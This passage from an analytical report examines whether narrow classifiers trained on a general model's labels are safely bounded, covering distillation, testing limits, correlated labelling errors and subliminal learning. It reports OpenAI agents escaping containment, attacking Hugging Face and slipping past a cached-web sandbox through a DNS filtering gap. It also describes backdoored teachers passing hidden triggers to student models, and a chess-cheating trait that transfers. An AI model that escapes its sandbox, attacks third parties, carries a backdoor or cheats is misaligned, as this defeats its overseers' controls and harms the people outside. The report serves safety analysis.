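The comparison is inexact. Ghita and colleagues made their small models by cutting pieces out of the teacher, so those models started with some of its weights, while a BERT-based filter starts with different ones. A score near chance also shows only that a model can't answer the exam questions as posed. The model could still hold traces of the knowledge, and further training might make them useful again.

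A general model can also be cheaper when a company has several jobs to do. *Foundry* (2025) describes small models of three-dimensional shapes for devices with limited computing power. The researchers compared one general student model with students that each learned a single task from a specialised teacher. The general student could be adapted both to classify objects and to divide them into parts. Under the same tight compression, the small specialists did poorly even at their own tasks. A marketplace that needs to filter listings, detect fraud and sort photographs might likewise find one broad model cheaper than three narrow ones.

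*Position* (2026) argues that businesses waste resources when they use one large language model for everything, and that they would do better to separate language understanding, stored knowledge and calculation, using small specialised models where possible. Which arrangement is cheaper probably depends on how many tasks there are and how much they have in common.

Drexler has an answer that doesn't depend on market prices. During training, developers can penalize computation more heavily than its actual cost would justify. A company could use the smallest filter that passes its tests, even if a larger one cost almost nothing extra. This would restore some of the selection for compactness that labelling lacks. But the filter would then be narrow because the company chose to make it so, and a competitor might not make the same choice.

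Drexler's 2023 view that general capabilities can support focused roles also rests partly on costs. He wrote that specialising a general model improves performance, lowers costs and makes behaviour more reliable, though he called the resulting task focus "flawed, but bounded". But he warned that a language model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent too. He also noted that although competition favours smaller and more efficient models, greater capability increases demand for them, so total use and its side effects can still grow.

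This substantially changes the claim about costs. In the 2019 version, efficient training was supposed to keep unrelated abilities out of a translation system. In the 2023 version, a broad model may keep those abilities while developers direct it to one job. The marketplace's filter is closer to the 2019 version if it is small, while a full-size general model used to sort headlines is closer to the 2023 version.

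### Testing a product that stays the same

Drexler thought the chance to test a stable product was perhaps the greatest advantage of separating development from use. Engineers can run the same trial many times on a filter with fixed weights and compare it with earlier versions. He expected developers to gain experience with families of similar systems, including the kinds of surprises they produce. He wrote that developers might avoid an odd failure or decide to tolerate it, but they would not ignore it.

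Tests on random samples often miss rare failures. If a filter makes no serious mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen listings, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 in 10,000. The filter could still make up to about 3,000 serious mistakes in 10 million listings. If a phrase that makes the filter fail occurs in one listing per million, a random test of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A seller who discovers the phrase can put it in every advertisement.

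Small models trained on a larger one's answers may be especially prone to this. *Position* argues that training a student model on answers without the reasoning behind them encourages it to learn shortcuts that fail when conditions change. For example, the marketplace's filter might learn that the word "antique" usually goes with the label "allowed", and keep following that rule after ivory dealers start using the word.

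It also matters where the correct answers in a test come from. Ghita and colleagues scored their students by agreement with the teacher, so a student could never do better than the teacher, and a mistake they shared would count as a success. Even the teacher's agreement with itself was imperfect. When it reasoned before answering, its labels matched those from another session only about 88 per cent of the time, because tiny differences in arithmetic built up over long outputs. (The researchers avoided this problem by taking their test labels from one session of short, direct answers.)

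For practical projects, they recommend having experts label a small set of examples, usually a few hundred, to calibrate the instructions and the teacher. These examples can reveal common mistakes that the teacher and student share. But a perfect result on 300 examples is compatible with an error rate of about 1 per cent.

The best defence of the claim about testing is that the marketplace's tests don't need to find every failure, since a failure produces only a wrong label, whatever phrase triggers it. Because the weights are fixed, engineers can also reproduce a reported failure and restore the previous version. A general model with tools offers much less of this protection, since a rare trigger might lead to nearly anything the tools allow.

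The filter's safety comes more from the limit on its outputs than from the tests. The tests measure how well it does its job and how often it causes the ordinary harms that the limit does not prevent.

### Narrow systems distilled from a generalist

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues come closest to discussing this situation directly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They are much more worried about general AI agents than Drexler was in 2019, and propose building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI instead. But they accept that narrow systems can be safer, and name distillation from a generalist model as one way to make them.

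They start from three things that make a system an agent: intelligence, goals, and the means to act on the world. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most, so removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. A narrow system has limited intelligence outside its field. Developers can also limit its actions, for instance by letting it only drive a car or operate a robot in a drug laboratory.

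Bengio and colleagues conclude only that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the systems' capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They also warn that narrow systems could collude. Their examples are mostly agents such as self-driving cars, so a filter that returns one of two labels should be an easier case.

By their definition, though, even the filter might have a goal in a very weak sense. They say that an ordinary classifier trained to match the probabilities in its data is not goal-directed, but that one that artificially gives double weight to one class does have a preference. A marketplace might well weight its filter this way if it considers missing a prohibited item worse than blocking a lawful one. The filter would still lack most of what makes an agent dangerous, since it has little general intelligence and almost no means to act.

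It is hard to imagine two such filters colluding, but they could still make the same mistakes. If the company trains a second classifier to check the first, and the same general model labels the examples for both, both may learn that model's errors. They would then agree on those errors without communicating, and the check would be less reliable than it seemed. Training the second classifier on labels from people, or from an unrelated model, would help.

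Drexler raised a similar concern in 2015. He wrote that his techniques could not ensure safety on their own, because someone could combine safe specialists into a system with few effective limits. For example, a filter that only labels listings is bounded. But if another program uses its labels to automatically close accounts, seize payments and report sellers to the police, we can infer little about the effects of the whole system from the filter's bounds.

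### If all four claims hold

Suppose the marketplace has done everything well, so the filter is small, it learned from bare labels, its weights stay fixed between refreshes, and experts have tested it on their own examples. The four claims then support a fairly strong conclusion about the deployed system: it can't do the general model's other work, it has little information beyond what its job needs, and it fails only by giving wrong labels. It is therefore a bounded service on any reasonable reading of Drexler.

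The argument that the filter is bounded doesn't extend to the general model. The model's weights are the same after the weekend's labelling as before, and whoever holds them can use them to write malicious software or run an agent. If thieves copied the weights on Sunday, they could do these things however narrow the filter was on Monday. The argument also doesn't show that the labelling run was safe, because a model with access to tools could have caused harm before it returned any labels.

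## The case that general capability and its risks only move upstream

The labelling run leaves the general model's weights exactly as they were. Someone who doubts that the marketplace has made anything safer can build an argument on that fact:

1. The narrow service depends on a general model.
2. Theft, misuse and failures in training are hazards of the model's weights and of whoever holds them.
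3. Using the model only to write labels removes none of these hazards.

If all three premises are true, general capability and its risks have moved to an earlier stage but are as large as before. The first premise comes from Matthew Barnett's 2023 criticism of comprehensive AI services. Barnett was writing about general models as a whole, so applying the premise to a model that only labels extends his point.

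### Why narrow services rest on general models

Many readers took Drexler's report to mean that developers would automate each task by training a new model from scratch, with as little computation as the task allows. Drexler may not have intended this, but it was the view Barnett objected to. Barnett thought this approach would be extremely wasteful once training a model to perform adequately takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training one model on broad data and then adapting it to each task takes less computation.

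Barnett gave a made-up example. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Then suppose instead that general ability costs $999 billion, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating *n* tasks is

from scratch: 1,000*n*

through a general model: 999 + *n*

The two routes cost the same for a single task. For 100 tasks, the first costs $100 trillion and the second about $1.1 trillion, or $11 billion a task. Barnett used these figures mainly to argue that automation could happen quickly, since the second route could take society from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything in one step. They also explain why a company that wants one small filter ends up with one that relies on a general model, because most of the cost is in the general model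 and someone else has already paid it.

Barnett still expected many finished products to be small, because general models cost more to run. This agrees with Drexler's claim about computing costs, but in Barnett's account the narrow product is developed last, from a general one.

The marketplace depends on the general model because of its price. Barbosa and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 comes to a little over two cents an advertisement, or about $212,500 for 10 million listings. If a person took ten seconds over each listing and earned $15 an hour, the work would take nearly 28,000 hours and cost about $417,000. The marketplace could therefore manage without the general model, though it would pay about twice as much and wait longer. So the first premise describes what companies find convenient, at least for a task as easy as this one.

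For some narrow skills, broad training may be a stricter requirement. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) looked for such cases in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using an artificial puzzle. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and the other 64 are data. Each switch is assigned four data positions, which the network has to discover. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

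The researchers trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, with only one in five examples showing the combined task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks learned the combined task, typically within the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it in 2 billion examples.

The first layer of a network probably learns the four small groups, and the next layer combines the results. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, so the simple tasks break up an otherwise hopeless search.

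Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The "broad" training their networks needed covered only five closely related tasks, far less than everything people have written. The experiment makes it plausible that a narrow skill can require training on its component skills, but it doesn't show how many component skills are involved in recognising an advertisement for ivory.

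### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

The same researchers compared two ways of getting a narrow network from a broad one. In distillation, a new small network learns to reproduce the large one's output probabilities. In pruning, engineers delete parts of the large network and retrain the rest to recover lost performance.

For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning reached the target of 97 per cent accuracy with fewer examples and fewer neurons. Neither distillation nor training from scratch could reach it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The researchers then tried predicting the text of Python programs. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, took much less data than distilling a new network from a model with 8 billion. Pruning had one advantage in this comparison, because the pruned network kept what Llama had learned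 in training while the distilled one started with nothing. But a company that already has a general model would have the same advantage.

Variant A of the marketplace is closer to distillation, because only labels pass from the general model to the filter. A pruned filter would be a piece of the general model itself, so some general capability might move downstream into the product and could be hard to remove. Deleting randomly chosen parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no separate Python section to keep. In the puzzle networks, a skill that researchers had tried to remove often partly returned after a little retraining. Adding a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero prevented this in those networks.

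Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned Llama could do. Ghita and colleagues found that a model cut to 16 per cent of its size scored near chance on a general exam, so how much general ability remains probably depends largely on how much of the model is removed. Still, a company that uses the method needing the least data may find it harder to defend the claim that its product is narrow.

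### Hazards that stay with the weights

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 are good evidence for the second premise, because they happened before any customer was involved. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible, which was not in any product, was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

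OpenAI tightened its controls, but a second escape followed on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent in training that was practising searches while OpenAI routed its web traffic to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

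A careful marketplace might also use a stored copy of the web as a precaution when a labeller needs to look things up. That is sensible, but OpenAI's safety case had relied on the same precaution and the agent got past it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with containment as the priority during research. 日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for the strict controls at that stage. The models have not finished the safety training and review required for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than the public would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves many actions that nobody checks individually, as does labelling 10 million listings over a weekend. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*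 had already required safeguards during the development of models at its highest risk level, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Both escapes, however, involved agents with tools. A developer that wanted only labels could skip training the model as an agent with tools, and would probably avoid that kind of accident. Few developers have a reason to skip it, because they want to sell the same model as a programmer and a research assistant, and Barnett's calculations show why this is profitable. The labeller on the marketplace has therefore usually been through risky training that labelling did not require.

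Misuse is easier to see with a model that anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

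| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 per cent |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81 per cent |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |

The cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If the marketplace downloads K3.1 Pro, the copy on its servers keeps the rest of that improvement, even if the marketplace uses it only to sort listings. Moonshot lowered the score by changing what the model learned, and no rule about how customers should use the weights would have lowered it.

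Built-in refusals offer weak protection. The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards failed to block work on exploits or offensive operations when British and American government institutes tested the model. Even where refusals work, someone who has the weights can often train the model to stop refusing.

### What label-only use does remove

The third premise is too strong. When a general model answers users directly, any of them can try to get it to do something its owner has forbidden. With offline use, a seller who posts a listing reaches only a classifier with two possible outputs. The seller could hide instructions in the listing for the general model to read at the next relabelling, but if that model has no tools, the worst result is a wrong label. Offline use therefore closes the route to misuse through the product, but the risks of theft, misuse by the holder and accidents in training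 remain.

With its premise corrected in this way, the argument is good, but its conclusion is about how much risk remains in the world, not about the filter. A government might compute tide tables on a machine that it also uses to simulate nuclear weapons. The machine needs guarding whatever job it is doing, but the printed table can only be used to look up when the water will be high.

To conclude that the filter is unbounded, someone would also have to assume that a system is only as bounded as everything that helped to make it. That assumption is too broad, because it would make any software written by people unbounded too. Programmers have general intelligence, can be bribed and can do a great deal of damage, yet nobody thinks a spelling checker is unbounded because a person wrote it.

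The objection applies more strongly to the pipeline. If the marketplace relabels every night, somebody must keep a general model running, and its weights need protection for as long as the relabeling continues.

### Total risk and added risk

A marketplace that is choosing a labeller can't do much about the total risk from general models. It can ask what its own use adds:

added risk = *R*(with the labelling run) − *R*(without it)

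Here *R* is the expected harm. If the general model exists anyway and labels listings without access to tools, the difference is close to zero.

Theft adds something only under certain arrangements. A marketplace that rents access creates no new copy of the weights. One that downloads public weights creates a copy that thieves have no reason to steal. But a supplier might install secret weights on the marketplace's own machines, which would give thieves another place to try. If each of *k* sites independently has a probability *q* of losing the weights in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

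1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 1 per cent, going from two sites to three raises that chance from 1.99 to 2.97 per cent.

The more general worry is that payments for labels can help fund the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. So a customer may be helping to fund a larger hazard than the one that exists now.

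One customer contributes little to the next model. If that model cost $1 billion to develop, the marketplace's $212,500 would cover about 0.02 per cent of it, even if the supplier spent every dollar on development. But about 4,700 such customers would cover the whole cost. If labelling became a large share of demand, it would be fair to hold it partly responsible for the next model and its hazards, even though each customer's order made almost no difference.

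Labelling may not fund the development of the most advanced models, since much of the work is undemanding. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, one of Moonshot's earlier models. A company that runs public weights on its own computers may pay the developer nothing.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the labelling run. If the marketplace would otherwise pay people to read the listings, the run adds the small amounts above. If it would send every new listing to a general model instead, training a filter probably reduces the risk, because it prevents misuse of the general model through the product and reduces the supplier's income. In the wildlife project, having GPT-4 label every week's advertisements would have cost about $884,000 a year, and the small classifiers saved most of that.

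### One labeller behind many services

Barnett also warned that if most AI systems are modified versions of a few general models, a fault in one of those models could spread throughout the economy. This problem can affect deployed systems however well developers guard the weights. A fault could also spread through labels, because filters that share no weights may have learned from the same labeller.

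You can't always tell from company names that two models are related. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, another American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. A marketplace that used Inkling to produce labels and Kimi to check them might think the check was independent. We can't tell from these examples how often models with shared origins make the same mistakes.

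A simple example illustrates the effect of shared mistakes. Suppose 50 marketplaces each train a filter that faithfully copies its labeller, and any given labeller has a 5 per cent chance of treating ivory described as resin as allowed. On average, 2.5 filters will let the ivory through, whether or not the marketplaces share a labeller. With 50 independent labellers, the number will usually be between zero and six. With a single labeller, there is a 95 per cent chance that no filter fails and a 5 per cent chance that all 50 do.

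Most real cases would fall between these extremes. If *n* is the number of filters, *e* the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* the correlation between any two failures, the variance of the number that fail is

*n e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With no correlation, the standard deviation in this example is about 1.5 filters. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to about 5.1. The average harm stays the same, but bad outcomes become much worse.

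Shared failures are also harder to notice. Investigators can spot three marketplaces out of 50 that let the ivory through, but no site stands out if all 50 do. Dealers can also reuse wording that gets past one filter, since it will probably get past the others.

Each filter is still as bounded as before. The danger is in the collection of filters, so someone who inspects them one at a time could miss it.

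The rate at which two models agree is a poor guide to whether they share mistakes. Two labellers that are each right about 90 per cent of the time will agree on about 82 per cent of listings even if their errors are independent, mostly because both are right. A better test is to take the listings that one labeller gets wrong and count how many the other also gets wrong. With independent errors that should be about 10 per cent, so 50 per cent would suggest that they share mistakes. This test requires a fairly large set of answers from human experts. In a set of 300, the first labeller would make only about 30 mistakes, enough to reveal a strong connection but not a weak one.

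### A few developers are easier to watch

Barnett also saw an advantage in having only a few base models. Developing the best ones costs so much that only a few firms can do it, and Barnett expected a firm a hundredfold behind the leader to have effectively no share of the market. Such a centralised industry should be easier to control, which Barnett thought might roughly offset the danger of inherited faults.

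OpenAI's pause supports this up to a point. One company was able to stop work on its most capable models for eleven days. It has since built a central system that can cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order to halt, 日本時事新聞 reports. Nobody could do that across thousands of narrow systems trained separately by different companies. Legislators also have fewer developers to place duties on.

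But OpenAI was overseeing itself, and this was its second pause in less than three months. Kahn takes the second escape as a sign that the improvements made after the first were not enough. Having few developers makes oversight easier to arrange but does not ensure that anyone does it well.

Even if only a few developers make general models, many people can hold copies. Once people download the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can't recall the copies or switch them off. Open models can also be close to closed ones in capability. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The advantage Barnett describes is therefore much greater for models whose developers keep the weights private.

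Controlling the developer of a general model does little about mistakes that have already reached deployed filters. If the developer corrects its model on Tuesday so that it recognises ivory sold as resin, a filter trained on labels the model wrote on Monday will still let the ivory through. The filter's owner has to relabel the listings and retrain the filter, and will only know to do so if someone kept a record of which model wrote the labels.

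## What labels carry into the task model

In variant A, the filter receives nothing from the general model except labels, so a mistake about resin has to reach it through them. The size of the labels limits what else can come along:

| Output of the general model | Bits per listing | Total for 10 million listings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label, yes or no | 1 | 1.25 megabytes |
| Soft label, one 16-bit probability | 16 | 20 megabytes |
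| Embedding, 768 numbers of 16 bits | 12,288 | about 15.4 gigabytes |

(The earlier figures for soft labels and embeddings were twice as high because they allowed four bytes per number.)

These are upper limits. If 5 per cent of the listings break the rules, an ideal compression program could shrink the hard labels to about 358 kilobytes, and much of that information could be inferred from the listings themselves.

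A short message can have a large effect if the receiver already has most of what it refers to. For example, two people with the same edition of a book can send each other a page number instead of a page. Similarly, a student model that starts from the weights its teacher had before someone changed it already has all of the teacher's original associations. The training data can then pass on a trait without describing it, by pushing the weights in a direction that already corresponds to that trait. A filter with unrelated weights doesn't share these associations, though it can still learn any pattern that the labels contain.

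### Labelling errors

Mistakes are the most ordinary thing that labels pass on. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which pushes the labels in a consistent direction. Systematic error is much worse for a filter. If the general model mislabels a random 10 per cent of ivory listings, a filter can still learn the general pattern from the rest and end up more accurate than its labels. But if the model always allows ivory described as resin, the filter has no correct labels for those listings to learn from.

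Systematic errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 2 per cent of the listings from each of two groups of sellers break the rules. The general model flags all of these, but it also flags 1 per cent of lawful listings from the first group and 3 per cent from the second, perhaps because it handles the second group's dialect badly. The labels are still about 98 per cent accurate, but the second group appears to break the rules 66 per cent more often than the first (4.94 per cent of its listings against 2.98). A filter trained on these labels can learn to repeat the same errors if it can recognise the dialect.

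Another labeller might put the first group at a disadvantage instead. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a model to label data means choosing an error profile, and that the resulting bias can differ in size and direction between models. Some biases are common to many models. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that language models match or beat crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks, but also tend to prefer longer and more detailed options, probably because human feedback rewarded length during their training. If a labeller had the same tendency with listings, its labels would favour sellers who write longer ones.

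Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, collected 13 million labels from 18 language models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common mistake was missing a real effect. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology with some models. It approached 70 per cent when a result was near the threshold of statistical significance.

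The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and better models made fewer of these errors, so the rates are probably lower now. But accuracy accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could explain, compared with 21 per cent for the nature of the task. A marketplace doesn't usually test hypotheses, but it may well use its filter to compare groups of sellers, and labelling errors most easily hide real differences between groups or create false ones when the differences are small.

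Labels from people also contain errors. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labeled more than 10,000 items and an expert later re-examined those on which people and models had disagreed. When the annotators applied a label, they were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But they often found only about half of the items that should have had a given label. The share they found was measured on the disputed items, so it probably exaggerates how much they missed overall. A tired moderator might similarly overlook ivory.

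Human labels are still valuable for checking. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, analyses based on just 100 human labels produced false positives about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for analyses that mixed human and model labels without correcting for error. Statistical corrections reduced the false positives but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. A hundred labels would be too few to train the marketplace's filter well, so the company would have to use them to measure the general model's errors.

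### Traits that leave no visible trace

Labelling errors are at least about the task. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
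2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student (that is, train it further) on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

The effect can be large. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and 25,800 lists, one student named the cat 87 per cent of the time. Another student, trained on the same lists by a different method, did so only 3 per cent of the time.

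The student may not acquire the preference that the word "love" implies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if every teacher favours the animal, the results cannot show whether the student has gained a preference for it or just a stronger association with the idea of it.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The usual explanation needs only a little calculus. Let *θ*₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from. Someone then changes the teacher's weights to *θ*₀ + *ε*Δ, where Δ is the direction of the change and *ε* its size, which is small. For an input *x*, let *J*(*x*) be the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The gap between the two models' outputs is then roughly

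teacher's output − student's output ≈ *ε J*(*x*)Δ

Training the student to reduce half the square of this gap changes its weights by

*δ* = *ηε J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ

where *η* is the learning rate. The product of this step with the teacher's direction shows whether the student is following the teacher:

*δ* · Δ = *ηε* ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, the step has a component in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on its output on *x*. This holds whatever *x* is about, even if *x* is a list of numbers.

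Moving towards the teacher isn't quite the same as acquiring the trait. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, treat this by splitting a student's step into a part along the teacher's direction and a perpendicular remainder, *δ* = *α*Δ + *r*. If *P* is the probability of showing the trait, it changes by about

*α*(∇*P* · Δ) + ∇*P* · *r*

The first term is positive when *α* is positive, because the teacher's change raised *P*. The second term can be positive or negative. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

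The original proof is also limited to the student's first step near the shared starting point, according to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026). Over a long training run, the student can match the teacher's outputs while drifting in other directions. The excerpted proof also requires the outputs to reveal the teacher's change, and a model with few outputs reveals less of it. The marketplace's filter has one output per listing, so *J*(*x*) has a single row. But that row differs from listing to listing, so 10 million listings could together reveal a good deal.

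Hard labels also weaken the argument. If a trait shifts the general model's probability of "prohibited" from 0.92 to 0.90, that change appears only in a soft label. A hard label changes only when the listing is close to the borderline. This is presumably why *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* calls the effect expected when a student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities and surprising when it is trained only on the teacher's choices.

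If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs also includes every other difference between the two models, and the derivatives no longer match. The square becomes a product of two different quantities and can be negative. If the architectures differ, Δ isn't a direction in the student's weights. The argument then doesn't apply, so it can't rule out that a trait will pass.

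The effect can also occur in small classifiers that share a starting point with their teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a test in which the teacher, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, has some spare outputs that play no part in its training. The student learns to match only the spare outputs, on artificial images, and never sees a digit or a digit label, yet it can still pick up some of the teacher's skill with digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) links the effect in this kind of test to gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) that stay aligned over many steps, so the first-order tendency apparently lasts beyond the first step.

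### Sampled outputs and full probabilities

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared hard and soft outputs using a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Their teachers answered normally but refused 99 to 100 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. Students then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions, none of which demonstrated the rule. Some students saw only the text of the responses, and others saw the teacher's probabilities for each next word. For the trigger that passed most easily, the students refused this share of triggered requests:

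| Student | After training on text | After training on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, same size as its teacher | 3.0 per cent | 69.0 per cent |
| Qwen3-0.6B, smaller than its teacher | 0.0 per cent | 19.0 per cent |
| Gemma-4B, same size as its teacher | 1.5 per cent | 85.5 per cent |
| Gemma-2B, smaller than its teacher | 0.0 per cent | 56.5 per cent |

The untouched models refused 0 to 1.5 per cent of the time, so the text passed on almost nothing. With three other triggers, students trained on probabilities refused 6.5 to 46 per cent of triggered requests. The two smaller students differ in size from their teachers, so they can't have started from their teachers' weights, yet they picked up much of the backdoor from the probabilities.

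Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on exam questions and found that some of the benefit passed to students even through lists of numbers, though the evidence for this is weaker. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, students gained 3.17 points on average, or about six questions. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.54 points from the trained teacher's number lists and 2.02 points from those of a teacher that had never trained on the exam. That is a difference of three questions, and most of the results come from a single training run.

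The same student had more convincing results on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, gaining 6.31 points from the trained teacher's numbers and losing 2.56 from the clean teacher's. But the smaller Gemma student's score on that test hardly changed, even though its teacher scored nearly 11 points higher.

With enough data, a backdoor can pass through sampled outputs too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, then trained students on lists of numbers it generated. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when a request contained a woman's name, and never otherwise. Another student trained on 4.5 million lists without the probabilities. It gave no French answers until about 3.4 million lists, then peaked at 17.0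 per cent and ended at 8.5 per cent.

The 4.5 million lists could hold up to 45 times as much information as the marketplace's 10 million labels, because a list of ten numbers below 1,000 can hold about 100 bits and a yes/no label can hold at most one.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that new skills are harder to pass on than ones the student partly has. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no student could know beforehand. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text could account for 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, while one that saw only the text could account for none. By contrast, students could already count the letters in a phrase with 27.3 per cent accuracy, and training on the text of a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised this to 59.8 per cent. In another test, students trained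 on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Those students saw the teacher's probabilities, so the result is stronger evidence about soft labels than about hard ones.

### Narrow outputs

The study by Hatami and colleagues shows that capacity does not settle what labels carry into the task model. They used models that read images as well as text. The teacher learned to prefer pictures of one animal, then counted coloured shapes in unrelated images and wrote eight two-digit numbers from a range of 25 set by the count. A control teacher with no preference did the same job. In the clearest case, a student of the teacher that preferred pandas picked the panda from six animals 40.42 per cent of the time, against 30.50 per cent for the control student.

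That student trained on 8,000 answers. Each answer has 25⁸ possible values, so it can hold about 37 bits of information, and the whole training set could hold at most 37 kilobytes. The marketplace's hard labels can hold about 34 times as much. Students trained on more answers usually moved further towards the teacher.

The result was also fragile. When the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always choosing the most likely ones, the panda effect fell from 9.92 points to 1.58. For preferences about faces, such as hats or beards, the differences in the tests shown ranged from 1.33 to 3.50 points, and some could have been due to chance.

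*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* covers a case closer to one with a fixed set of answers. The trait is a tendency to pick a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, whatever answer it stands for. It passed to students in seven of the eight models tested, with shifts from less than 0.2 points to roughly 10. A filter could show a similar bias, such as a slight tendency to return "allowed" regardless of the listing.

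Even scores alone can pass a judge's preference to a student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the student no text from another model. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time, and a judge that favoured a particular animal scored them. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely. Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge favoured a different animal, in 48 combinations of model, animal pair and type of list. They excluded two combinations that failed a quality check and established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges. In two combinations, replacing the scores with a ranking of the eight attempts made no detectable difference.

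These shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of two animal names by about 7 per cent, and the students' freely chosen answers changed in only two combinations. Whether the judge was told to love or hate an animal also mattered less than which animal it was. Switching the instruction from love to hate left most of the judge's preferences about numbers unchanged, which supports the suspicion that much of what passes to the students is an association with the animal.

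The study's results for judges built on other models are the most useful for the marketplace. Kim and Choi tried judges from another model family in all 46 combinations and larger judges in 16 tests, and detected no transfer in any of them. The animal still affected these judges' scores, but the attempts that benefited were different and didn't move the student towards the animal. An effect too small to detect could still exist, since even the same-model effects were small, although as a group those were clearly larger.

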